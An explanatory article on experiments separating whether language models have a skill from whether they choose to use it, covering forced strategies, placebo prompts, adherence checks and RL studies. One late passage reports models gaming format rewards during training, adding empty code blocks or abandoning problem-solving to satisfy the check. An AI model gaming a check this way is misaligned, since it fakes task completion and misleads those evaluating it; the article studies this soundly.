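# Behavioral experiments that separate having a skill from choosing to use it in language models

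## What it means to have a skill and not use it

When a language model gets a problem wrong, it may be unable to carry out the method the problem needs, or it may be able to but never try. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers run behavioral experiments in which they make the model use a particular method and compare the result with what it does when left alone.

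In an invented example, a gambler loses half of a pile of coins and then one more coin. This happens three times, leaving two coins, and a model is asked how many there were at the start. Without further instruction, the model might guess a starting number, work through the three losses, get the wrong result, guess again and settle on a wrong answer. The experimenter then adds one sentence to the prompt, the text that the model receives: "Start from the last number and undo each step." The model now correctly writes that the pile held 6 coins before the third loss, 14 before the second and 30 before the first. The added sentence supplied the idea of working backward but none of the arithmetic, so the model could already do the arithmetic before the sentence was added.

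A *strategy* is a general way of attacking a problem, such as working backward, writing a short computer program, or checking a result before giving it. *Execution* means carrying out a strategy correctly once it is in use, and having a skill here means executing reliably. *Strategy selection* is which strategy the model uses, and at what point in its answer, when nobody tells it what to do. Saying that a model "chooses" a strategy means only that the strategy appears in its answers with a certain frequency. In the *free condition* of an experiment, the model chooses its own strategy, and in the *forced condition*, the experimenter imposes one. Because models do not always follow instructions, a careful experiment includes an *adherence check*, which tests whether the model used the strategy the experimenter asked for.

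The distinction matters most when people try to understand what training has done to a model. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or earn rewards. Developers often train it further using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and the training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The resulting *RL-trained model* usually scores higher than its base model. But because the reward depends only on the final answer, it rises whether the model gets better at executing a strategy or only picks a good strategy more often. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain is new skill.

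Chance also affects whether a model uses a skill. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore work backward on one run and guess on the next. Each run is called a *sample*. The chance that one sampled answer is correct is *pass@1*, and the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct is *pass@k*. If each independent try at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 16% of the time has a pass@16 of about 94%.

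A high pass@k shows that the model can produce correct answers, but not why they are rare. A 16% success rate could come from a good strategy that the model uses on one run in five and executes correctly four times out of five, while every other strategy fails. It could also come from a single strategy that the model uses every time and fails to execute correctly in 84% of cases. More sampling will not distinguish these cases, because for any given k, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a single run succeeds.

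An experimenter can test whether a model has a skill it rarely uses by writing the first part of the answer ("Before the third loss there were") and letting the model go on from there. This is called *prefilling*, and it works because a model only ever continues the text in front of it. If prefilling raises the success rate from 16% to 80%, the model had the skill but rarely started using it on its own.

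### The same score from two different changes

For a model that uses one strategy per answer, accuracy is a sum over strategies:

accuracy = Σ P(s) × P(correct | s)

P(s) is the chance that the model chooses strategy s, and P(correct | s) is the chance that it succeeds after choosing s. The sum is valid only if each answer falls under exactly one strategy. If the model guesses first and checks afterward, the experimenter must either count that as a separate strategy or track the model's choices step by step.

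Suppose a base model uses strategy A on 20% of problems and strategy B on the other 80%. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 30%. The model's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, which is 40%.

Two RL-trained versions of this model could reach the same score, one by learning when to use a skill it already had and the other by getting better at the strategies themselves. The first chooses A on 90% of problems and executes both strategies as well as before, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%. The second still uses A on only 20% of problems, but it now executes A at 95% and B at 70%, so it scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7, also 75%.

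| Model | Uses A when free | Accuracy when free | Accuracy when forced to use A | Accuracy when forced to use B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| RL-trained, new choices | 90% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| RL-trained, better execution | 20% | 75% | 95% | 70% |

The two trained models would be indistinguishable on a leaderboard, but forcing them to use each strategy in turn separates them. An experimenter could also read the answers they give when free to choose, and count how often each strategy appears and succeeds. That would work in this simple example, but with real problems the success rates from this count are unreliable, for a reason that psychologists discovered by studying people.

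Researchers need to run the forced conditions on the trained models as much as on the base model. They often report a *recovery rate*, the share of the RL-trained model's accuracy gain that an intervention on the base model reproduces. In this example, forcing A on the base model raises its accuracy by 40 points, while training raised it by 35, so the recovery rate is 114%. The rate is the same for both trained models because the calculation uses nothing about a trained model except its score. It does not measure the share of the gain that came from better choices, since the second model's choices have not changed at all. A high recovery rate shows that the base model had enough unused skill to account for a gain of that size, but not whether training drew on it.

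Real training probably changes both factors, and then their separate gains don't add up to the total. A model with both the new choices and the better execution would score 92.5%, a gain of 52.5 points, but each change alone adds 35 points, for a sum of 70. The gains overlap because a model that uses A nine times out of ten benefits little from being better at B. The share of the improvement due to selection may therefore have no single value, even when every number in the table is known exactly.

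### Children who could rehearse and did not

Developmental psychologists faced the same puzzle in the 1960s. Young children remember lists less well than older children, who often rehearse, meaning they repeat the items to themselves. Young children might gain nothing from rehearsal, or they might benefit from it but not do it.

Flavell, Beach and Chinsky looked for rehearsal in 1966, with 20 children from each of three school grades, aged about 5, 7 and 10. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*. An experimenter pointed to some of seven pictures, one every two seconds, and the child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order. On some trials the child first waited 15 seconds under a toy space helmet with its visor down. A second experimenter, who had practiced lip-reading and could not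 see the pictures, watched the child's mouth. The task did not require speech. Only 2 of the 5-year-olds named the pictures to themselves, compared with 12 of the 7-year-olds and 17 of the 10-year-olds. But almost all of the 5-year-olds could name the pictures when asked.

Flavell and his colleagues interpreted this as a *production deficiency*, in which the child does not produce a helpful behavior unprompted. The thesis *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* describes the rival idea, a *mediational deficiency*, in which the child says the right words at the right time but is less able than an older child to use them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to get the silent children to rehearse and see whether they remember more, because observing their silence is not enough.

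In 1967, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell studied rehearsal in 89 children from the St. Paul area of Minnesota. Children who did not rehearse on their own recalled less than those who did. With a little instruction they rehearsed, and their recall rose to about the level of the spontaneous rehearsers. When the experimenters then left the choice to them, more than half of these children stopped rehearsing, even though it had improved their recall. They could execute the strategy well, but the instruction had hardly changed whether they selected it. In the preschool thesis, younger children who repeated the names under instruction, in a period set aside for it, also recalled more pictures.

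A learner trained to use a strategy on one task may not use it on others. Kramer and Engle (1981) trained children to rehearse and found better recall on the trained task, but no such gain on other tasks that tested whether the strategy would carry over.

Elliott and colleagues repeated the 1966 experiment in 17 laboratories with 977 children. Speech again became more common between ages 5 and 7, but 76% of the 5-year-olds named pictures at least sometimes, compared with 10% in the original. One possible reason is that each child had more chances to show the behavior, with 16 trials in the two main tasks instead of 6. Another is that preschool attendance had become more common, which may have made children readier to speak up in front of researchers.

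The first of these explanations also applies directly to language models. A claim that a model never uses a strategy often reflects how many answers the researcher read. If a strategy appears in 5% of a model's answers, a researcher who reads six answers will miss it about three times out of four, while one who reads a hundred will almost certainly see it.

The replication also gives some evidence on the effect of instruction. In a final round, the children had to name each picture aloud as it appeared. They then spoke more during the 15-second wait, on average 2.92 instances against 2.04, and remembered longer lists. This round always came last, so practice might have helped, though that seems unlikely for children under 10, who on average had done slightly worse on the second of the two earlier tasks than on the first.

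### Strategies that people use without benefit

Learners with a production deficiency perform better when they are made to use the strategy, but sometimes learners use a strategy and don't improve, which psychologists call a *utilization deficiency*. Miller et al. (1994), in *What causes a memory strategy utilization deficiency*, studied children who came up with an appropriate strategy on their own but whose recall benefited little or not at all. They found evidence for two causes. Some children failed to connect the task with what they knew about familiar events, and some failed to link the strategy to a second one that it needed. The second cause could also apply to a language model, which might set up the right equation when told to but have no reliable way of solving it.

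Another explanation is effort. Frick et al. (2022) discuss clustering, which means grouping related items to remember them better. They explain that a new strategy can take so much effort at first that too little is left for remembering. Language models probably have nothing like effort, but a long method can still use up the length limit on an answer or give the model more chances to make a mistake.

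Bjorklund et al. (1997), in *Instructing children to use memory strategies*, reviewed nearly 30 years of memory training research, covering 39 studies with 76 conditions. They classified children as having a production deficiency if training increased both strategy use and memory, and a utilization deficiency if it increased strategy use but improved memory little or not at all. If neither increased, they counted the training as a failure. More than half of the conditions showed a utilization deficiency of some type. It was more common in younger children, and when training combined several procedures, such as an instruction and a rationale, rather than giving an instruction alone.

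The sorting depends on measuring strategy use separately from memory. Memory scores alone would not distinguish a child who rehearsed without benefit from one who ignored the instruction, because neither child's score would improve. Experiments on language models need adherence checks for the same reason. Suppose accuracy stays at 40% after a model is told to work backward. If the model did work backward, the strategy does not help it, but if it went on guessing, the experiment has shown only that it did not follow the instruction. Accuracy may also rise while strategy use does not, a possibility the scheme for children leaves out. The instruction has then helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model write more, and the gain is no evidence about the strategy.

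Even if a model always uses the assigned strategy, failure in the forced condition is harder to interpret than success. P(correct | s) can be low because the model executes a good strategy badly or because it correctly executes a strategy that doesn't suit the problem. To tell which, researchers have to read the model's work or test the strategy on problems it is known to suit.

The review *Memory Strategy Development* questioned whether psychology needed this new category of deficiency. It argued that the category blurred older theoretical distinctions and assumed a straight path from no benefit to skilled use, when children's development is much more varied. This is a fair objection to the label. A learner may get some benefit on some problems from a half-mastered strategy, so a success rate for each kind of problem is more informative than calling the learner "deficient".

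### The choice/no-choice method

Those success rates are difficult to get by watching people solve problems freely. People tend to use a strategy on the problems that suit it, so the success rates for different strategies come from different sets of problems. In an invented example, half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, a model succeeds 90% of the time if it writes code and 80% if it answers directly. On hard ones, the rates are 50% and 20%. Code is better on both, but the model uses it on 90% of the hard problems and only 10% of the easy ones. Someone who tallies the results when the model chooses freely will find that code succeeds 54% of the time and direct answers 74%, and will conclude that the model should stop writing code. Forcing the model to use each strategy on every problem gives 70% for code and 50% for direct answers.

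Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and younger adults strategy choices in multiplication*, introduced the *choice/no-choice method* to measure a strategy's speed and accuracy independently of where people choose to use it. Each participant solves problems however they like in the choice condition, and must use one given strategy on every problem in each no-choice condition. In three experiments, people of about 20 and about 70 multiplied multidigit numbers in their heads, with pencil and paper, or with a calculator. The differences in speed and accuracy between the strategies were the strongest predictor of how often people chose each one on a given problem, so both age groups mostly chose sensibly.

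Other researchers applied the method to different tasks. Lemaire and Lecacheur, in *Applying the choice/no-choice methodology*, let third- and fifth-graders choose whether to use a dictionary when writing down words, then required each approach in turn. The brain-imaging study *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection* used two strategies for estimating a product. For 36 × 52, one can round both numbers up, to 40 × 60 = 2,400, or both down, to 30 × 50 = 1,500. Rounding down comes closer to the true product, 1,872. Participants had to find the better strategy and carry it out in the choice condition, but only had to carry out the strategy they were given in the no-choice condition. Someone who rounds and multiplies perfectly can still do badly in the choice condition by picking the worse strategy.

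Asking people which strategy they used is a weak substitute for either condition. *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* explains that people may over-report strategies that stand out and under-report fast, automatic ones, and that young children may lack the words to describe what they did. A language model's own account of how it solved a problem deserves at least as much suspicion, though researchers can inspect its written work.

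The fullest example concerns long division. In *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010) gave 362 Dutch sixth-graders nine division problems that they could solve on paper or in their heads. The pupils then got new versions of the four most demanding problems and had to write out their work. An answer without written work would count as wrong. The free problems always came first so that the writing rule could not influence how pupils chose to solve them. Nearly all of the pupils followed the rule. Between 2 and 13 pupils wrote nothing on each of the four problems, and the researchers left those answers out of the comparison.

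On the nine problems where pupils could choose their method, mental answers were right about 75% of the time and written ones about 77%. The rates were this close because pupils did most of their mental arithmetic on the five easier problems, such as 663 ÷ 3, where both strategies succeeded about 82% of the time. On the four demanding problems, mental answers were right 53% of the time and written ones 74%. But that 21-point gap compares different pupils, and perhaps those who wrote were simply better at division. The forced condition avoids this problem by comparing pupils with themselves. Pupils who had worked a problem in their heads did better on a matching problem when they had to write, by an amount equivalent to going from a 50% to a 66% chance of a correct answer. Strong and weak pupils gained equally.

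These pupils knew a written method but did not use it where it would have helped. Hickendorff and colleagues draw that conclusion with the reservation that they measured accuracy and not time. A pupil who calculates mentally may be giving up a few correct answers for speed. A choice of method that looks poor on one measure can be reasonable on another, and the same is true of a model that has learned to keep its answers short.

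A person can also carry out a strategy differently when forced to use it than when free to choose it. On one of the four problems, once the rule required writing, 89% of the pupils who had chosen to write in the free condition used the most structured layout, a running column of subtractions, compared with 66% of those who wrote only because of the rule. The forced group also used more wrong or unclear procedures (14% against 2% on one problem). They may simply have had less practice at written division, or being forced to write may itself have made their work messier. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, but pupils who had written when free did about equally well when forced to write, so the rule by itself did no visible harm to those already comfortable with the strategy.

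Similarly, in the memory replication, the younger children seemed to benefit somewhat more from speaking of their own accord than from speaking on instruction, although the statistical support was slight. Siegler and Lemaire found that people did better when they could choose a strategy than when they could not. This could be because people matched strategies to problems well, or because they carried out a strategy less skillfully when told to use it. The success rate under a forced strategy is therefore an estimate of what the learner can do with it, and quite possibly a low one.

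Some of this is easier with language models. Pupils remember what they have just done, so Hickendorff and colleagues needed twin problems and a fixed order. An experimenter can give a model the same problem a thousand times under each condition without any run affecting the next. The experimenter can also force the model to use the strategy it chose freely on that problem. If accuracy drops, the forcing itself does harm. But some ways of steering a model come close to telling it the solution, whereas telling a pupil to "write it down" gives no information about the answer.

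The main designs differ in how they steer the model. The experimenter can name a strategy in the prompt. *Priming* gets the model to use a strategy by showing it examples, either in the prompt or through brief fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). An *oracle hint* is guidance for one problem, written by someone who knows a correct solution. In *prefilling*, the experimenter supplies the opening of the answer, and a related design interrupts the answer partway through to make the model check its work. In other experiments, a trained model makes the choices while the base model does the writing, or graders score the choice of strategy and its execution separately.

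## Telling the model in words which strategy to use

The most direct way to impose a strategy is to ask for it. An experimenter gives a model the same problems under several prompts. One prompt, the free condition, contains only the problem. Each of the others also names a strategy and describes how to carry it out, as in the sentence about the gambler's coins, "Start from the last number and undo each step." If accuracy rises with that sentence, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model could already work backward and seldom did.

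Adding any sentence to the prompt can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning. The experiment therefore needs one more condition, an irrelevant instruction of about the same length, such as "Write the answer in clear and complete English sentences." Some researchers call this a *placebo*. The effect of the strategy is the accuracy with the strategy instruction minus the accuracy with the placebo. Comparing only with the bare problem would mix the effect of the strategy with the effect of adding words.

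### Writing a placebo

A placebo prompt should match the real instruction in everything except the strategy. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), the prompts that described persuasion strategies were longer than the plain ones. The researchers therefore wrote a general prompt about persuasiveness that contained no strategy and made it longer than the average strategy prompt.

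*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same control to study a model's internal activity. The real instruction was a warning against seeing correlations that are not there. For two of the tasks, the placebo was only a request to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice. Both prompts changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the warning substantially increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning.

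A stricter placebo keeps the form of the instruction but removes or replaces its useful content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, either removes the relevant information about an error or gives the model information from a different task. To test strategies, the experimenter could tell the model to work backward on a problem that calls for a different strategy, keeping the tone, length and layout of the real instruction.

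General instructions can have sizable effects. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared named prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, using eight model configurations with no separate allowance of text for reasoning. Asking for a plan first raised accuracy by 4.61 percentage points, asking for step-by-step reasoning by 4.41, and two prompts that gave the model a role by 4.25 and 3.92. Repeating the prompt, which adds length but no content, did not improve accuracy. Because such different instructions produced similar gains, most of the improvement probably came from something they share, such as getting the model to write out its work before it answers. Testing only planning would therefore have given planning too much credit.

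### Checking that the model obeyed

Models often do not follow the instruction. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models, which write a long stretch of reasoning before their answer, would begin that reasoning with a particular sentence when asked. On 198 graduate-level science questions, only two models complied more than half the time, and both barely did. Some others put the sentence at the start of the final answer instead, where it could no longer affect the reasoning. If a model cannot reliably copy one sentence into its reasoning, an experimenter should not assume that it will adopt a whole method there.

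Models can also stop following the instructed strategy as problems get harder. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models that can read images had to follow a path of connected dots. Even when the prompt included tracing procedures the models had written themselves, they moved from dot to dot only in sparse pictures. In crowded pictures, they switched to reconstructing the whole figure from rings, angles and distances. An experimenter who checked adherence only on easy problems would have missed this switch and attributed failures to tracing when the models weren't tracing.

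A check on whether a model used the suggested strategy must not depend on whether its answer is right. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 read each solution and judged whether it had "correctly executed" the suggested strategies, which meant applying them in a way that substantively contributed to a valid solution. Correct solutions scored higher, but a solution that follows the strategy and then goes wrong can hardly count under this definition. Such solutions are the ones that reveal a lack of skill, so graders have to judge the method separately from the result to find them.

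### Four strategies for puzzles about liars

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) did this by hand in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, using TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. In one puzzle, A says that if C is truthful, then B is a liar. B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is truthful.

In the strategy Zhang and colleagues call *supposition following*, a solver begins with a guess, such as that A lies. Then C, who vouches for A, also lies. But A's statement only concerns the case where C is truthful, so it cannot be false, and A cannot be lying. In *chain construction*, the solver works from the statements without guessing. C's statement means that A and C are of the same type, so B, who says they differ, is a liar. That makes A's statement true, so A and C are both truthful. The other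 two strategies are harder to tell apart. The *compound strategy* repeatedly combines relationships into intermediate conclusions, and the *concatenation strategy* joins two or more statements into a single conclusion.

The researchers first tried describing a strategy with a definition alone, a definition and a template to fill in, or a definition and abstract reasoning steps. They read a few answers and kept the version with steps because it produced the best adherence. They then labeled 100 answers per prompt from two models: Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

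| Instruction | Phi-4: use of the strategy, without and with the instruction | Phi-4: accuracy | R1-Distill: use of the strategy, without and with the instruction | R1-Distill: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.2% | | 63.4% |
| Supposition following | 88%, 99% | 45.1% | 64%, 81% | 62.7% |
| Chain construction | 12%, 61% | 49.0% | 11%, 53% | 62.5% |
| Compound strategy | 12%, 81% | 47.1% | 34%, 78% | 61.4% |
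| Concatenation strategy | 17%, 55% | 47.4% | 2%, 32% | 63.0% |

The instructions clearly changed how the models wrote, yet accuracy hardly moved. Because obedience was partial, the change in accuracy understates whatever effect the strategy had on the answers that switched. If an instruction affects accuracy only through the strategy, the average effect on those answers is

(change in accuracy) ÷ (change in use of the strategy).

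For chain construction in Phi-4, that is 1.8 points divided by 0.49, or about 3.7 points. This estimate is uncertain because chance alone can easily produce a 1.8-point difference on 2,400 puzzles. The instruction to use supposition following is less informative because Phi-4 already used that strategy in 88% of its answers.

The labels are also loosely defined. Any answer in which each step follows logically from the last counts as chain construction, and words such as "link" or "concatenate" count strongly toward concatenation. A model could repeat those words from the prompt without changing its reasoning much.

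A flat average can also hide effects that cancel out. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house, Phi-4 scored 27.3% without a strategy instruction and between 25.1% and 27.0% with each of four instructions. All four raised its accuracy on the easy puzzles, from 58.6% to between 62.9% and 65.3%, and lowered it on the hard ones, from 15.1% to between 9.4% and 12.7%. Since four different strategies had the same effect, the cause may be the detailed step-by-step format that the prompts share. A placebo prompt in the same format would have tested this. Qwen3-8B, the other model tried on these puzzles, did not show this pattern.

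### Success on any of four tries

Zhang and colleagues also calculated an *oracle* accuracy (unrelated to oracle hints), which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the four strategy prompts led to the right answer. On TruthQuest, Phi-4 reached an oracle accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 47.2% accuracy without an instruction. R1-Distill reached 90.1%, compared with 63.4%. The researchers conclude that the models could do much better if they picked the right strategy for each puzzle, but that they can't do so without help.

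The comparison is unfair, because the oracle gets four tries and the single prompt gets one. The extra tries alone could produce Phi-4's entire gain. A model for which the choice of strategy makes no difference could get almost exactly the observed scores. If it never solved 13% of the puzzles and solved each of the others on 54% of its tries with any prompt, it would score 47% on one try and 83% if success on any of four tries counted.

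The missing control is four samples from one prompt (pass@4). If pass@4 were also about 83%, sampling would explain the oracle's advantage. If it were 65%, the different strategies would be solving puzzles that repeated tries with one prompt miss. The ZebraLogic results fit the sampling explanation. Qwen3-8B solves over 90% of the easy puzzles and under 10% of the hard ones with every prompt, so further tries would solve few more, and its oracle is only 4.4 points above its score without an instruction.

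A more direct test would run every prompt many times on every puzzle. The experimenter would use half the runs to find the best prompt for each puzzle and the other half to measure how well that prompt does. If certain strategies suit certain puzzles, the chosen prompts will still do better than the others in the second half. If they did best only by chance, accuracy will fall back to about 47%.

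Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model choosing freely does no better than one with an imposed strategy. But if all four strategies work equally well on a given puzzle, even a perfect chooser would do no better. Their results could mean that the model chooses badly, but they fit at least as well with the choice not mattering on these puzzles.

They also combined the four answers by taking the most common one, which doesn't require knowing which is right. This brought Phi-4 to 54.9% on TruthQuest, about 6 points above its best single prompt. The result needs the same control, because taking the most common answer from repeated runs of one prompt often raises accuracy too. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares prompts at a fixed number of samples and at a fixed cost, which removes the advantage of extra tries. *Sample More, Reflect Less*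 (2026) compares methods such as self-criticism on small models and finds that none beat repeated sampling at equal cost in any of four settings.

### Python that no computer runs

Naming a strategy can change accuracy much more than it did on the liar puzzles. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained heavily on mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In 65.0% of its answers, the model wrote a Python program, often followed by a prediction of the program's output, because it had no way to run code. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*.

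Answers that used code were right 60.9% of the time, and plain-language answers 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for plain language, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) These rates come from the free condition, where the model chose its own method, so it may have written code on the problems that suited it. To test this, the researchers steered eight models toward code with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python".

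| Model | Answers with code when free | Accuracy when free | Accuracy with the Python sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
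| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |

Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly, as you would expect if they were good at code reasoning but used it too rarely. The Llama models, which never wrote code on their own, got much worse, and may be bad at code reasoning.

Qwen2.5-7B does not fit this account so well. It already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. Even if the sentence had switched all the other answers to code and they had all been wrong, accuracy would have dropped by less than 5 points, but it dropped by 19. The sentence must have lowered accuracy in some way other than by changing how often the model used code.

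It is also unclear whether the sentence was an instruction. According to the paper, the researchers forced the model's answer to begin with it (prefilling), but in a later post the Spurious Rewards team said it was added to the user's prompt. A model can ignore a request in the prompt more easily than a sentence that already begins its own answer.

### What random rewards changed

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points. When they rewarded answers at random, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points, and the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so this gain is hard to explain as new mathematical skill.

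They attribute this to the training algorithm, which limits how far each round of updates can move the probability of a piece of text, in proportion to its current probability. With a limit of 20%, text with a probability of 2% can rise to at most 2.4% in one round. For text at 85%, the ceiling would be 102%, so the limit never stops it from rising. The limit therefore restricts rare text more than common text, and training shifts the model toward what it already tends to write. This model tended to write code, which was also its more accurate strategy. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, although some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that such training mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are.

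As this explanation predicts, the model trained with random rewards chose a better strategy more often but was no better at executing it. After 150 training steps, accuracy had risen from 23.9% to 69.0% on the problems where the model switched from plain language to code. On the problems where it wrote code both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%.

Training with correct rewards instead made code more common at first and then less common. After 150 steps, the model wrote code on 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 before training, and 78.2% of its answers were right. It gained 144 correct answers overall, 76 of them on problems where it did not switch between code and plain language. On the 103 problems it answered in plain language both before and after training, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%.

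Choosing between code and plain language cannot explain that rise. The model may have become better at mathematics in words, or it may have made better choices within its plain-language answers, such as which theorem to apply. It may also have learned to repeat itself less. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and Shao and colleagues improved the models' accuracy by rewarding only the absence of repetition.

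The researchers also tried to block the switch to code. They combined several rewards with a rule that any answer containing the word "python" earned nothing. Under this rule, rewards for putting the answer in the right format no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewards for particular wrong answers improved its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code reasoning is therefore only one of the ways the model can reach a higher score.

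Based on these results, the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test training methods on several model families and include random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. These rewards serve the same purpose in training experiments as irrelevant instructions do in prompting experiments.

### Dummy Latin as a prompt

The team had also tried replacing the usual instructions with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, before the problem. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8%, 19.4 points higher than with the default prompt and 4.4 points higher than with the Python sentence. It scored only 61.6% and 63.2% with two prompts that other research groups had written for such tests.

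Easier grading explains little of the 19-point gain in accuracy. A program could read the final answer in 84.1% of the responses to the Latin prompt, up from 78.9% with the default, an increase of about 5 points.

The gain from the Python sentence alone is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an unused skill in code reasoning. Measured against training with correct rewards, the Python sentence has a recovery rate of 52%. The dummy Latin has a higher rate, 67%, even though its gain does not suggest that the model had an unused skill in Latin.

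The Latin prompt might have worked by making the model write code more often, in which case both prompts would have elicited the same skill, the Latin one by accident. If the share of answers with code stayed near 65%, the Latin prompt must have helped in some other way, perhaps by replacing a default prompt that lowered the model's performance. Counting the answers with code under each prompt would distinguish these possibilities.

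The Latin paragraph is also not a matched placebo for the Python sentence, because it is much longer. If the Python sentence began the answer, a matched placebo would be a short irrelevant sentence in the same place. Shao and colleagues note that randomly picked text does not always help, so a single placebo can be unusually good or bad by luck. An experimenter should try a range of irrelevant texts and check whether the strategy instruction does better than nearly all of them.

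Other work also finds that irrelevant text can affect performance. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that long strings of meaningless symbols in a prompt improve performance, particularly on reasoning tasks, and attributes this to a shift in the model's internal activity. A phrase that looks irrelevant to people may also work as a cue because of the training text it appeared in. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explores this possibility with the opening words of answers. The Qwen results are also open to doubt because the baseline scores were low and the training data may have included test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines the concern about training data.

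The better evidence for an unused skill is that the separate results fit together. The two models that were more accurate with code when free to choose their method gained the most from the sentence prompting them to use Python. Random rewards helped mainly on problems where the model switched to code, and forbidding code removed the gain from at least one reward. The dummy Latin result does not explain this pattern, but it leaves uncertain how much the skill contributed.

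### The same instruction before and during training

An instruction that does nothing for an untrained model might still be useful during training. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested five instructions on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The instructions asked it to reason first, make a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that did not exist. In one condition, the model received an instruction only when it took the tests. In the other, it received the instruction throughout reinforcement learning on about 30,000 mathematics problems. Half of the reward depended on a correct answer and half on the requested format.

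| Instruction | Average score, instruction at test time only | Average score, instruction throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Reason first | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Make a plan | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Write code | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Recall knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Use nonexistent examples | 26.1% | 47.6% |

The model averaged 40.6% over the five tests with no instruction and no training, so none of the instructions helped at test time. The low score for the nonexistent examples comes mostly from a programming test on which the model produced no usable code and scored zero.

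The results on a test of graduate-level science questions cast doubt on the test-time condition. The model scored exactly 24.24% under every instruction and without any, and its answers had the same average length each time, 534.29 tokens (words or pieces of words). Five different instructions would be very unlikely to leave the average length unchanged to two decimal places, so they most likely never reached the model on this test. An adherence check would have caught the problem. Scores do vary on the three mathematics tests, but no instruction beat the plain prompt on average there either.

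Training raised the average score with every instruction, but the comparison doesn't show whether the instructions contributed, because the trained models had also been trained on thousands of problems and the prompted model had not. Isolating the instruction's effect would require a model trained on the same problems with a neutral prompt. The wording may have mattered little, since four of the five trained models scored within about 2 points of each other, and the highest average came with an instruction that referred to missing examples, which is close to a placebo.

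Training also did not guarantee that a model would use the requested strategy. The model trained to write code often solved the problem in words, then added a code block containing only a comment that no Python was necessary, which satisfied the required format without using the strategy. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, learned to respond to the planning instruction with even less substance. It earned the reward for format but stopped solving problems, and its MATH-500 score fell from 49.4% to zero. A check for the requested format alone would have passed both models.

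The smaller experiments on other models gave mixed results. Llama 3.1-8B improved only slightly with training, from an average of 7.6% to 10.3% with the reasoning instruction and 9.4% with the planning instruction. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialized in programming, rose from 31.3% to 44.9% after training with the instruction to reason, but only to 33.6% with the instruction to write code. Training a model with the instruction that seems to suit it best does not always improve it most.

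### When an instruction does not help

Stronger models may gain from advice that harms weaker ones. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, identified the order of steps in successful answers and told models to follow it. For a dilemma, the model should first isolate the conflicting positions, then think of possible resolutions and trace where each one leads. The guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, while weaker models lost accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have reasoning abilities they do not use on their own. The gain supports this to the extent that it exceeds what empty guidance of the same length would produce. The weaker models' loss is harder to interpret, because they may have been unable to carry out the steps,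 misunderstood them, or been distracted by the longer prompt.

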